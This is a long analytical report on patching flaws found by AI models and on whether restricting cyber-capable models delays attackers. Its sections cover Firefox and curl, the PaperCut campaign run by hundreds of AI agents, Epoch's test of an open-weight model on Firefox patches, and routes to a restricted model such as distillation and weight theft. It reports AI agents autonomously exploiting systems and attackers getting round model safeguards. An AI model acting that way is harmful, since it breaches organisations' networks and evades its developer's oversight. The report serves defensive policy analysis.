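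In October, Anthropic offered projects a service called OSS Scanner. Projects that sign up get the model's reports directly, without review by Anthropic or a 90-day deadline, and can pause them at any time. The service saves time mainly by handing the checking to maintainers. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends it only to projects that already keep up with their serious reports. In a trial of an early version, professional testers examined 97 findings that the scanner had rated high or critical. According to Help Net Security, 85 of them met Anthropic's standard for reporting, 11 were real but duplicates, and one was wrong. That's a very good result, but maintainers still have to decide what each bug means for their own users.

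### Vendors that fix their own code

Mozilla went much faster. It had been using AI models to search its Firefox browser for security flaws since February. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) quotes Mozilla's account that Claude Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security bugs in Firefox 148. An early version of Mythos Preview then led to fixes for 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, which came out in April. Mozilla both found and fixed these flaws, so the number found is the same as the number fixed.

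Other companies may have fixed far fewer bugs than they found. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do. The roughly 50 Glasswing partners together had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Anthropic's May update, where these figures appear, doesn't give the number fixed by Cloudflare or by the partners as a whole. There are some indirect signs of progress. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, put more than five times as many patches as usual into one release, and Microsoft expected its own patch numbers to keep rising for some time.

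Anthropic's business customers, who patched 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with the public Opus 4.7, worked the same way. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* describes the procedure. A user chooses code for the model to scan, and the model explains each finding, gives a confidence rating, and drafts instructions for a patch. The user can then open those instructions in a coding tool and work on the patch. A company fixing its own software doesn't have to convince outsiders that a flaw is real or agree with them on when to publish it.

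Those customers patched about 100 flaws a day, while open-source maintainers patched about three a day of those Anthropic reported. Part of the gap is an artefact of what was counted, since a company can fix a trivial bug in its own code without anyone else judging whether it mattered. Anthropic also doesn't say how many companies took part or how severe their flaws were.

OpenAI's numbers are larger and harder to interpret. By June its scanning tool, Codex Security, had examined more than 30,000 codebases. According to OpenAI, people had marked over 70,000 findings as fixed, and an automatic check had classified over 500,000 as fixed. The company doesn't say how many of these an attacker could have exploited.

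Firms can also pay staff to repair code that volunteers wrote. IBM and Red Hat say they have found and fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in Java libraries, and they adapt each fix to the older versions that customers still run. But Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that the companies named no libraries and gave no CVE numbers or severity ratings, so outsiders can't check the claim.

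### Why volunteers take longer

Many important projects depend on very few people. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard which found that, in 94% of the widely used open-source projects studied, fewer than ten developers had written more than 90% of the code added in a year. If a project with two volunteers receives 200 reports, it can't move engineers from other work for a month to handle them, as a company could.

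The reports have also improved, which creates more work. In January, Stenberg ended curl's payments for bug reports because so many were AI-generated nonsense. By May almost all the reports were legitimate, and they were still arriving at the same pace, according to anderegg.ca's *On curl and Mythos* (2026). Maintainers have to read every report, and a legitimate one also needs a patch, a test and perhaps an advisory.

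Reports and enquiries to OpenSSL's security team rose from about nine a month to about 70 by August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. If each took two hours to read and check (an invented figure), that work would have grown from 18 hours a month to 140, close to a full-time job, without counting time spent on fixes. Many of these reports overlap. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, called the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" in May because people using the same AI tools kept reporting the same bugs.

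Maintainers want to know about flaws in their software, but some asked Anthropic to send fewer reports, saying they needed more time to design patches. Under coordinated disclosure, each report also comes with a deadline. A project that received 45 reports in one day would have to stop other work and finish a fix every two days to meet a 90-day deadline for all of them. Rushed patches can break software or fix the flaw only partly. Sending reports steadily, with the most serious first, probably gets more flaws fixed than sending them in a large batch.

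### Patch the Planet

OpenAI designed its main open-source programme, Patch the Planet, around this shortage. It started the programme in June with the security firm Trail of Bits, and more than 30 projects agreed to take part, including curl, Go and Python. OpenAI pays security researchers and gives them its models. The researchers ask maintainers what to examine and how to report findings. They then check the findings, remove duplicates and test proposed patches before sending anything to the maintainers. The researchers therefore do much of the checking that OSS Scanner leaves to maintainers.

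The programme began with a five-day sprint that produced hundreds of issues for review and dozens of patches that maintainers merged into their code. Not all of the issues are confirmed vulnerabilities, so the two numbers don't give a success rate. Dozens of merged patches in five days is still fast compared with the 97 that Anthropic knew of in May, which suggests that skilled help can be more useful to a project than additional findings. However, the projects had volunteered, and five days of concentrated effort is weak evidence of the pace a programme can keep up for a year.

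OpenAI has been vaguer about operating systems and browsers. It says it used its models to discover critical vulnerabilities in major browsers and in systems such as FreeBSD and the Linux kernel, and to generate patches for them. It also says GPT-5.5 and Codex Security helped defenders identify and validate flaws in Firefox, Safari, OpenBSD and V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome. The June announcement gives no counts. Maintainers may reject a model's patch or have to rewrite it, so these claims don't show how many flaws the vendors fixed.

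### What Firefox and curl show

In May, curl's maintainers received a Mythos Preview scan of their 178,000 lines of code that listed five vulnerabilities. The team confirmed one, of low severity, and judged another to be an ordinary bug and the other three false alarms, according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic's Mythos Identifies Low-Severity Vulnerability in cURL*. Daniel Stenberg concluded that the excitement around the model was "primarily marketing", as Machine Herald's *curl's Daniel Stenberg Says Anthropic's Mythos Found One Low-Severity Bug* (2026) reports.

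The Mythos scan probably missed a good many flaws in curl, even though outsiders had already been searching the code with AI tools for months. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, announced an October release that fixed 22 flaws. The team had brought the release forward because one of them was rather significant. By November it had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, though some may be in code written after May. A single scan is a weak test of a model, as Carlini and colleagues' thousand runs over OpenBSD suggest. People found most of curl's known flaws this year without the Mythos scan.

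Stenberg's team tried again with OSS Scanner and got 45 reports on 5 November. The scanner had rated one flaw medium and 44 low. The team confirmed five (11%) as vulnerabilities, all low, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The last report had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it described. The share of confirmed vulnerabilities is low partly because curl recently raised its bar for what counts as one. Stenberg thinks the reports are of high quality but call bugs vulnerabilities far too often, and he may leave the programme if the findings stay this trivial.

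His experience is a fair warning about counting findings, but it doesn't apply to all software. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library on billions of devices, and wrote an exploit that forged the certificates browsers use to recognise a bank's website. The maintainers have patched the flaw. VulnCheck objects that attackers have used only two of the 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic. Mosk's data put the usual share at about 1%, which would be about four, and with numbers this small the difference could easily be chance.

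Mozilla's case shows that a well-staffed vendor can turn many findings into fixes within weeks. It is less clear how much of the jump from 22 to 271 came from the new model. Mozilla's engineers had gained experience in the meantime, and the company said its custom harness, the software that gave the model tools and checked its results, was central to the work. Some of the 271 were weaknesses in secondary defences that an attacker could use only together with other flaws. Mozilla also said it had seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. The benefit was volume, since no human team could have found so many bugs so quickly.

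In November, Help Net Security reported that GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 Firefox flaws that earlier AI testing had missed. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, was premature in saying that the browser's defects are finite and defenders can "finally find them all".

Nobody has published a comparison of a restricted model and a public model on the same code with the same tools and budget, which would settle how much the restricted model adds. OpenAI's benchmark scores from June come closest. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities, the restricted GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% and the general GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. On SEC-bench Pro, which tests finding flaws in complex software and proving they exist, the scores were 69.8% and 63.1%. The gap was much wider on ExploitGym, at 39.5% against 25.95%. OpenAI ran these tests itself, but Anthropic draws a similar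 distinction. It concedes that public models already find large numbers of vulnerabilities, but claims that Mythos Preview is better at finding the most sophisticated ones and at exploiting them.

A model's ability to write exploits is the main reason to keep it from the public, but it also helps defenders, because a working exploit shows that a flaw is real. This is especially useful to a company like Cloudflare, which has thousands of findings to confirm and engineers ready to fix them. Volunteers can also check reports sooner, but they gain less because they still have to find time to write the patches, and a public model could already have given them more bugs than they can fix.

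## From published patch to protected system

A fix to the volunteers' compression library does not protect the hospital until its scanner runs the new code, but attackers can learn from the fix as soon as they can read it. The patch gap between those two moments consists of two intervals.

Suppose the volunteers put the corrected line into the library's public code on day 46 and release the new version on day 50. For those four days, even the most careful user is exposed because there is no update to install. A second interval runs from day 50 until each user installs the update. Suppose the hospital installs it on day 120 because it has to wait for the scanner's manufacturer.

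Publishing the fix made the hospital less safe for a while. If only a restricted model could have found the flaw, and attackers get an equally good model on day 180, an unpatched hospital would have been safe from this flaw until day 180 if the fix had never been published. With the fix published, the hospital is exposed from day 46 until it installs the patch on day 120 to anyone whose weaker model can work out the flaw from the fix. The hospital is still better off overall, because it is safe from the flaw after day 120, but a hospital that never installs the patch is worse off because its exposure starts on day 46 instead of day 180.

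Weaker models can do this because a patch narrows the search. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* reports Google's explanation that the attacker can concentrate on a few sources, such as the old and new code, the release notes and published research, while looking for a zero-day means analysing far more.

Anthropic has measured how often the method works. From 18 recent Firefox patches, Mythos Preview built eight working exploits on its own. From 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code Microsoft keeps private, it built eight that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Anthropic's public models, with their safeguards off, also built some exploits, but fewer. Attackers can choose among patches, so their overall chance of success can be higher than the rate for a single patch. If each patch has an independent 8-in-18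 chance of yielding an exploit, an update with three patches yields at least one about 83% of the time.

### Before the update ships

In autumn 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI tested whether an attacker with modest means could strike before an update shipped. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes the test, which used GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download. GLM 5.3 is the strongest open-weight model on the cyber index in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

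The test covered six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. For each one, the model could use only what was public when that version came out, including fixes that Mozilla had added to its public source code but not yet shipped. It had up to 48 hours to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer. It succeeded against all six, and the visitor only had to load the page. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. A criminal could have used the same access to steal saved passwords, or the cookies that keep people logged in to their accounts.

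The $1,000 excludes preparation costs. Epoch spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work as a whole, or over $16,000 per version, including a realistic offline environment and early trials. An attacker would also have to pay for some of this preparation, but only once.

The six successes were also less independent than they look. In the attacks on the most recent versions, the fix alone was not enough to get the model past Firefox's protections, so it also used a separate, unpublished flaw. According to a Russian press account, *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), the model found that flaw afresh each time. This is strong evidence of the model's ability, but one repair could have stopped several of the attacks. Epoch reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. Similar attacks should now be harder, but the experiment did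 not measure how much harder.

Epoch made no progress against Chrome after spending around $100,000. Ament and colleagues warn against reading much into this, since better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. Attacking Chrome users who are behind on their updates can also cost far less. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw, along with another known flaw. The model combined the two into an exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention, for $20.40.

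Anthropic was arguing against the release of such models, and its exploit was for one type of processor. Still, the two results are consistent. Epoch targeted people running the current version of Chrome, while Anthropic used flaws that were already known. On this evidence, keeping software up to date raised the cost of an attack from about $20 to more than $100,000.

### Four days after the advisory

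Many organisations use PaperCut software to track and charge for printing. In late August 2026, its maker confirmed that attackers were exploiting two flaws in it and released emergency patches, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (2026). The patches came too late for the victims of those first attacks, but many more organisations had a chance to install them.

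GreyNoise, a security company that watches attackers through its network of internet sensors, reconstructed what one attacker did next. The attacker, probably a Russian speaker, used hundreds of AI agents, which ran on OpenAI's coding tool Codex but with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A second firm found the attacker's exposed working files, and Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* describes the same progression from research to mass attack.

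| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 August | PaperCut publishes its advisory |
| 31 August, 14:45 | The attacker downloads the advisory and the software from before and after the patch |
| 31 August, 18:40 | He runs code on a real victim's server, in Australia |
| 31 August, 21:00 | He has administrator rights over that victim's whole network |
| 1 September, 08:30 | The agents begin the mass campaign and break into 11 organisations in 26 seconds |
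| 1 September, 23:12 | The attacker has access to more than 223 PaperCut systems |
| 2 September, 15:46 | Last recorded break-in |

He eventually compromised at least 440 PaperCut installations at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. Nearly half of the installations were in education, which GreyNoise attributes to the kinds of organisations that buy PaperCut.

The advisory came out on a Thursday, and the attacker started the following Monday and reached his first victim in less than four hours. A school whose IT staff work office hours had about two working days to learn of the flaw, test the fix and install it. It was lucky to have that long, because a more attentive criminal could have started before the weekend. Security researchers had working exploits, made with AI, within a day of the flaws becoming known, according to OKDIARIO's *La era de los ataques autónomos con IA ha llegado*.

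The damage varied widely between victims. GreyNoise identified only 12 organisations, about 3%, where the attacker gained domain-administrator rights, meaning control over the accounts and computers of the whole network. This took him between 5 and 144 minutes. Twelve is a minimum, though, because he left many victims alone after the first break-in. He also collected passwords or other credentials from 280 installations, and he or a buyer could use them later.

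At some victims, the attacker took over the network using two flaws with CVE numbers from 2021, which the organisations had left unfixed for years. Others ran the print software PaperCut on the server that controls the network, or under an administrator's account, so anyone who broke into PaperCut also gained control of the network.

The attackers didn't need a restricted model because DeepSeek's was good enough once they had a patch to compare and many unpatched servers to attack. GreyNoise did not compare the campaign with one run by people alone, so we can't tell from its figures how much of the speed came from AI. A person could also have compared the patched and unpatched versions, but probably couldn't have worked on hundreds of victims at once.

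### Attacks without an attacker at the keyboard

The PaperCut attacker's software paused about 80 minutes into his work for his permission to continue. Others have since tried to operate without this approval step.

Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that in early September, Google's threat-intelligence group had not seen anyone use a fully autonomous attack system against real targets. By 16 November it had seen one, a program called exploit_agent. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) summarises Google's account of the program, which investigators found on a server that its operator had left open to the internet. The program connects to several AI models, some run locally and some from the leading developers. Without human involvement, it compares the code of popular web applications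 before and after a patch, looks for the flaw, writes an exploit and runs it.

The same server held data stolen from victims, but exploit_agent may not have stolen it, since the operator also kept ordinary scripts there for guessing passwords and keeping control of hacked websites. A note in one of the files described the program as a pilot. So Google has good evidence that somebody automated the whole path from patch to attack, but much weaker evidence that it worked on a large scale. Google also notes that today's attack agents are fast but leave traces that make them easier to catch.

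Even an unreliable program of this kind can shorten the second interval. The PaperCut customers had four days because a human attacker didn't target them until the fourth. A program that constantly checks for new patches leaves them only the hours it takes to write the exploit.

### What the figures count

Data on attacks is much better than data on patch installation. The figure Lbath and colleagues cite for large organisations, over half a year, covers software on users' computers, not servers or industrial equipment. GreyNoise counted victims, not PaperCut's customers, so nobody can calculate from its report what share of servers had the fix by 31 August. The victims with unpatched vulnerabilities from 2021 prove that some organisations take years to patch, but not how common this is.

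Google's September analysis found that disclosed flaws and exploits both nearly doubled between January and August 2026. If so, the share of flaws that attackers use hardly changed, which is consistent with Mosk's figure of about 1%. But an IT department still had roughly twice as many dangerous flaws to deal with each month.

Google separately counts zero-days that attackers exploited. According to NTN24, the average was eight a month in 2025 and 11 a month in 2026, then the count reached 22 in August. One month is not enough to establish a trend. But if the number stays that high, installing patches faster will help less, because the first victims of a zero-day have no patch to install.

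Counts of exploited flaws also don't measure the number of victims. The PaperCut campaign adds two entries to a list of exploited vulnerabilities, and would add the same two if the attacker had stopped after his first server in Australia. AI agents could therefore do far more damage with each flaw without raising the share of flaws that are exploited. This is a reason not to take too much comfort from Mosk's result that early access to Mythos Preview led to many more disclosures and no increase in exploited vulnerabilities.

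Defenders can't rely on the number of published exploits either. After PHP, a language that runs many websites, received patches for two flaws on 21 October, people posted hundreds of supposed exploits that did not work. The security community had to check them all during the days when people should have been installing the patches.

### Equipment that has to keep running

A water company can't restart its pump controllers at lunchtime, as an office can with a print server. Suppose it updates them only during planned shutdowns, every six months (an invented figure, but not an extreme one). A patch released on a random day then waits three months on average to be installed, even if everyone does their job perfectly. Before the shutdown, engineers have to establish that the new version works with their pumps, because a faulty update could cut off the water, just as an attack could. Hospitals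 have the same difficulty with scanners and infusion pumps. Some equipment is still in use after its manufacturer has closed, and then nobody will write a patch for it.

For such systems, no plausible head start is long enough to rely on patching alone. If attackers are six months behind the chosen defenders and the vendor needs two of those months, a company that shuts down every six months has about a two-in-three chance of a shutdown in the remaining four. In the meantime, the network around the pumps is mostly what protects them. Thirteen of the compromised PaperCut installations were in manufacturing, energy or utilities. A hacked print server in a utility's office could be a disaster if the office network is connected to the pumps, but is otherwise a nuisance.

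### Shipping fixes sooner

The first interval is easier to shorten because the vendor controls it. In September, starting with version 153, Google moved Chrome from a new version every four weeks to one every two weeks, as Chrome for Developers' *Fresher features, faster fixes* announced. TechRadar's *Google Chrome will now ship security updates every two weeks* (2026) reports that one purpose was to cut the time between a fix appearing in Chrome's public code and reaching users, and that Microsoft, Mozilla and Brave are making similar changes. Smaller security updates come between the full versions. Firefox and Chrome both now ship updates weekly, and Lilly's *Record AI Bug Fixes Push Google To Twice-Weekly Chrome Updates* (2026) reports that Google is trying out two a week.

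A simple calculation shows how much this helps. Suppose updates ship every T days, and a fix becomes public at a random moment and goes out with the next update. An attacker who needs e days to build an exploit (with e smaller than T) then has an average of (T − e)²/(2T) days to use it before the update ships. The results below use the slowest and fastest times that Epoch allowed or observed.

| Time between updates | Exposure if an exploit takes 48 hours | Exposure if it takes 12 hours |
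|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 12.1 days | 13.5 days |
| 2 weeks | 5.1 days | 6.5 days |
| 1 week | 1.8 days | 3.0 days |
| Half a week | 0.3 days | 1.3 days |

Cutting the time between updates from one week to half a week removes most of the exposure to the slower attacker and more than half of the exposure to the faster one. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because many fixes spend longer in a test version first. They also cover only the time before the update ships. Someone who leaves the browser open for ten days without restarting it gains very little from a second update each week.

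Frequent updates give the vendor less time to test each one, although smaller updates make it easier to trace what went wrong. Users also have to restart more often, and some will put it off. Google is working on a way to patch Chrome without disturbing open tabs, so that updates would no longer depend on users' willingness to restart.

Ament and colleagues also recommend that vendors keep a fix private until they are ready to ship it. This would almost eliminate the first interval, but an open-source project that does so loses outside review of its most delicate changes, and volunteers on a small project may have nowhere private to test them. The secrecy also ends when the fix is released, as Anthropic's results on Windows show. Ament and colleagues further suggest not patching several flaws at once if an attacker could combine them, which means leaving one of them open for longer. This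 is strange advice for a vendor, and it makes sense only if nobody else is likely to find the flaw left unpatched.

### Getting fixes installed

Automatic updates are the most effective remedy for slow installation because the vendor doesn't have to wait for millions of people to decide to install a patch. But a bad update also reaches everyone. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, including some at airlines and hospitals. Vendors can limit this risk by updating a small share of machines first and waiting for reports of problems. But attackers can study the fix once the first machines receive it, and the other machines remain exposed to exploits until they are updated too.

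Faster testing eases that conflict. An organisation that keeps a test copy of its important systems, with automated checks that its own software still works, can approve an update in an afternoon instead of waiting for next month's maintenance weekend. A bank can afford this, but a school with one technician usually can't, and schools made up much of the PaperCut attacker's list.

Governments mostly use deadlines to speed up patching. In the UK, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) backs a certification scheme called Cyber Essentials, which gives organisations 14 days to install fixes for critical and high-risk flaws. A 2021 directive from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, normally gave federal agencies two weeks to fix newly listed flaws that attackers were already using, though CISA can set a shorter deadline. These rules help a lot with organisations that take years to patch.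 But the PaperCut campaign ended six days after the advisory, so a school could have met the 14-day deadline and still been a victim. A uniform two-day deadline would not solve this, because many organisations would miss it or skip testing to meet it. It makes more sense to require very fast patching for servers that anyone on the internet can reach, and to allow more time for the rest.

### Holding out until the fix is in

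An organisation that can't patch at once can often make the flaw hard to reach. When PaperCut released its fixes, it also urged customers to block access to the server from the public internet. The attacker built his target lists by scanning the internet, so he would very likely have missed a blocked server. Changing a firewall rule takes minutes and doesn't require testing the new software. It may cut off people who print from home or from their phones, but most organisations can tolerate that for a week.

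Other protections have to be in place beforehand. In at least one case, a web application firewall, a filter in front of the server that blocks suspicious requests, stopped the PaperCut attacker. GreyNoise concludes that traditional hardening still helps against AI agents. The attacker took over only a small number of networks completely, which is consistent with this conclusion, although he didn't try everywhere.

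UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026) describes the full log of an earlier campaign, in which an AI agent chose targets and launched exploits after a single prompt from a human. The agent got stuck on three servers running Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, because automatic login was off. This ordinary setting protected the servers' owners, but the agent then looked for other products with more installations and a better chance of success.

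Hardening also protects against flaws nobody has found yet, but it depends on the same overworked people as patching does. Those who had left flaws unpatched since 2021 are less likely than others to have separated their networks.

### Who has to act after the vendor

The AI developer and the vendor control much more of this process for some kinds of software than for others. A browser vendor writes the fix, chooses the release date and delivers the update, and the user only has to restart. When Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, most of the benefit probably reached users without anyone else doing much. Vendor-first patching works best in cases like this. The time before a patch is published also matters most here, because users are protected so soon afterward.

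PaperCut has a cloud version, which the vendor can update for all customers, and a version that runs on the customer's own server, which the attacker broke into. The company had written patches, published an advisory and told people how to protect themselves in the meantime, but 395 organisations were still open to attack days later. A better model or more money for the vendor would not have changed this unless it had led to the discovery of the flaws before any attacker knew of them. Even then, the same customers would have had to install the fix.

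Getting a fix from the volunteers' library to its users involves more people than in either of the other cases. After the volunteers release it, the scanner's manufacturer, the hospital's technicians and perhaps a regulator must all act, and patients aren't safe until the slowest of them has done so. The volunteers usually don't know who uses their code, so they can't warn those users.

A developer that directs model access to vendors can therefore count on results mainly where those vendors also control the updates. Elsewhere, customers have to install each patch from the programme before someone uses a model to work out the flaw it fixes and exploit it, and models that can do this are already free to download. It would help to choose vendors partly by how they deliver their fixes, and to spend some of the money on the people who install them. Anthropic's original commitment of model credits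 and open-source donations set nothing aside for those people, such as the technician at the school.

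## How long restriction keeps the capability from attackers

Anthropic could keep Mythos Preview from the public but had no control over what other companies built or gave away. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) argues that restricting a model delays only those who lack another route to a comparable capability. If a criminal can download an equally good model a week later, the restriction delays them by only a week.

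Whether two models are comparable depends on the task. By Commey's definition, a model can be an adequate substitute for finding flaws but not for breaking into a network unaided. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) cites Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks as a primary reason for its limited release. A model that found as many flaws but couldn't exploit them would therefore have been only a partial substitute.

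### Routes to a substitute

A rival developer can reach the same level independently, and in this case one came close almost at once. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability the institute had ever observed. To the extent that the two models were comparable, restricting Mythos Preview protected people only as well as the safeguards on the public version of GPT-5.5 did.

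An open-weight release takes away that protection too, because the developer can't monitor or recall copies that run on other people's machines.

An attacker who steals the weights has the restricted model itself. Stealing them probably takes the resources of a state or a very capable criminal group. A successful thief has strong reason to keep the theft secret, so outsiders can't tell when one has happened. Any public estimate of how long attackers went without a capability is therefore a maximum for the best-equipped attackers.

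Copying a model through a hosted service, known as distillation, is cheaper. The copier sends the model many prompts and trains a new model on the answers. This works less well against a restricted model, because the copier can usually reach only related public models, and the copy can't learn from answers that the filters blocked. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is weak at writing exploits. This is plausible but unproven.

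Attackers can also buy access through an intermediary who has an approved account and passes on their requests. When only 50 well-known organisations had Mythos Preview, a reseller would have been easy to notice. Resale is easier now that individuals can apply for some Mythos models, but the developer still monitors the buyer's requests, and the buyer loses all access when the account closes.

An attacker needs only one of these routes. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of the five has an independent one-in-five chance of opening within six months. The chance that at least one opens is then about 67%. A developer that secures its weights perfectly removes one route and lowers that chance only to 59%.

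### States, gangs and opportunists

Commey separates sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminal groups, from opportunists. Sophisticated attackers can try several routes to a restricted capability at once and pay for specialists and hardware. They were finding and exploiting zero-days long before models could, so a restricted model would mainly let them do more of this, faster. Opportunists use whatever is cheap and easy to get. They have almost no route to the model while it is restricted, so a public release gives them nearly all of its benefit.

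Opportunistic attackers quickly notice when a new release makes attacks easier. In June, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the predecessor of the model in Epoch's Firefox experiment. A security consultant says in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) that within two weeks, people on Russian-language hacking forums were discussing how easily they could get round its limits.

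The division isn't clean, since the PaperCut attacker knew how to run hundreds of agents but got by with a DeepSeek model. For a while after a release, hardware also separates attackers who can run the model themselves from those who can't. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, so at one byte each the weights alone take up about 750 gigabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, in Tom's Hardware, raises the same objection to the more alarming accounts of the model. A gang can rent suitable machines, but an opportunist is more likely to pay for a hosted version, whose host can in principle see what he is doing, or to settle for the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash.

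### Four to seven months

In July 2026, AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. AISI matched each open-weight model it tested with the closed model that had done about equally well, then counted the months between their releases.

AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from ones a data analyst could manage to ones that need ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind. AISI also tested the models on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network with about 20 machines, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Open-weight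 models from the first nine months of 2025 had trailed by six to ten months, so the gap was closing.

AISI treats the network result as the weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. A model may also stall on a network because it can't keep to a long plan, rather than because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step. Only eight of the 70 short tasks were at expert level, where restriction matters most. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models. A patient attacker would make that effort, so the true gap may have been slightly shorter.

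A more serious limit is that GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from before Mythos Preview. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat April's jump. A lag that stays constant while models improve gradually can grow when one model improves suddenly.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also judged GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 in cyber capability. Yet Sivesind (2026) had claimed in a 1 July *Alert* headline that GLM-5.2 "Just Matched Mythos on Bug-Finding", based on narrow tests of detecting vulnerabilities. Even if that was right about detection, Opus 4.6 had been far behind Mythos Preview at building exploits, so it would have been wrong to conclude from the headline that the head start was over.

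A weaker model's lower price partly makes up for its lack of skill. On tasks that both models always solved, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, at advertised prices. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore try about 45 times as many targets with V4-Pro. The extra attempts help the attacker find easy victims, but they don't help with a step that the model can't do at all.

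### GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 was the first open-weight model with a serious claim to match Mythos Preview at writing exploits. Z.ai announced it on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In the meantime, vetted security partners helped evaluate the model, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai had in effect created its own defender-first window, but two weeks is barely enough to triage a large batch of findings.

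If Z.ai kept to its schedule, it published the weights on 28 August, 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. The weights were public by 6 September at the latest, 152 days after the announcement. By then, most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects still had no known patch.

Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes all the improvement over GLM-5.2 to further training of the same base model. The score on ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing, rose from 24.4% to 54.4% in two months. Kimi K3, the best open-weight model on that test a few weeks earlier, had scored 32%, according to CAISI. A developer that can more than double its score without building a new base model can close a gap quickly, and the average lag of earlier models is of little use for predicting when that will happen.

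Several groups have compared GLM-5.3 with American models. Irregular, in the last row, is a company that tests the security of AI systems.

| Test | Run by | GLM-5.3 | American model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: reproducing known flaws | Z.ai | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: average progress towards an exploit | Z.ai | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| ExploitGym: exploits within six hours | Z.ai | 130 of 869 | Best in the comparison: 293 of 869 |
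| ExploitBench: complete exploits | Anthropic | 50 of 410 | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Binary Exploitation: full control of a program | Anthropic | 4% | Mythos Preview: 6% |
| Multi-stage attack scenarios | Irregular | 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10 |

The Mythos 5 scores come from eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* gives Irregular's results and cautions that its two tests were not identical.

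GLM-5.3 matched the newer American models at reproducing known flaws but was well behind them at exploiting flaws or carrying out a whole attack. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that Z.ai concedes the model is better at the early stages. Anthropic's tests look more favourable to GLM-5.3 because they compare it with Mythos Preview, which dates from April. Anthropic had launched the stronger Mythos 5 in June, so an open-weight model could match the April model and still be far behind the frontier.

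### What 50 against 56 proves

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 29 September 2026) reports Anthropic's results and concludes that the models Project Glasswing was meant to prepare for "have now arrived". The main evidence is that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56.

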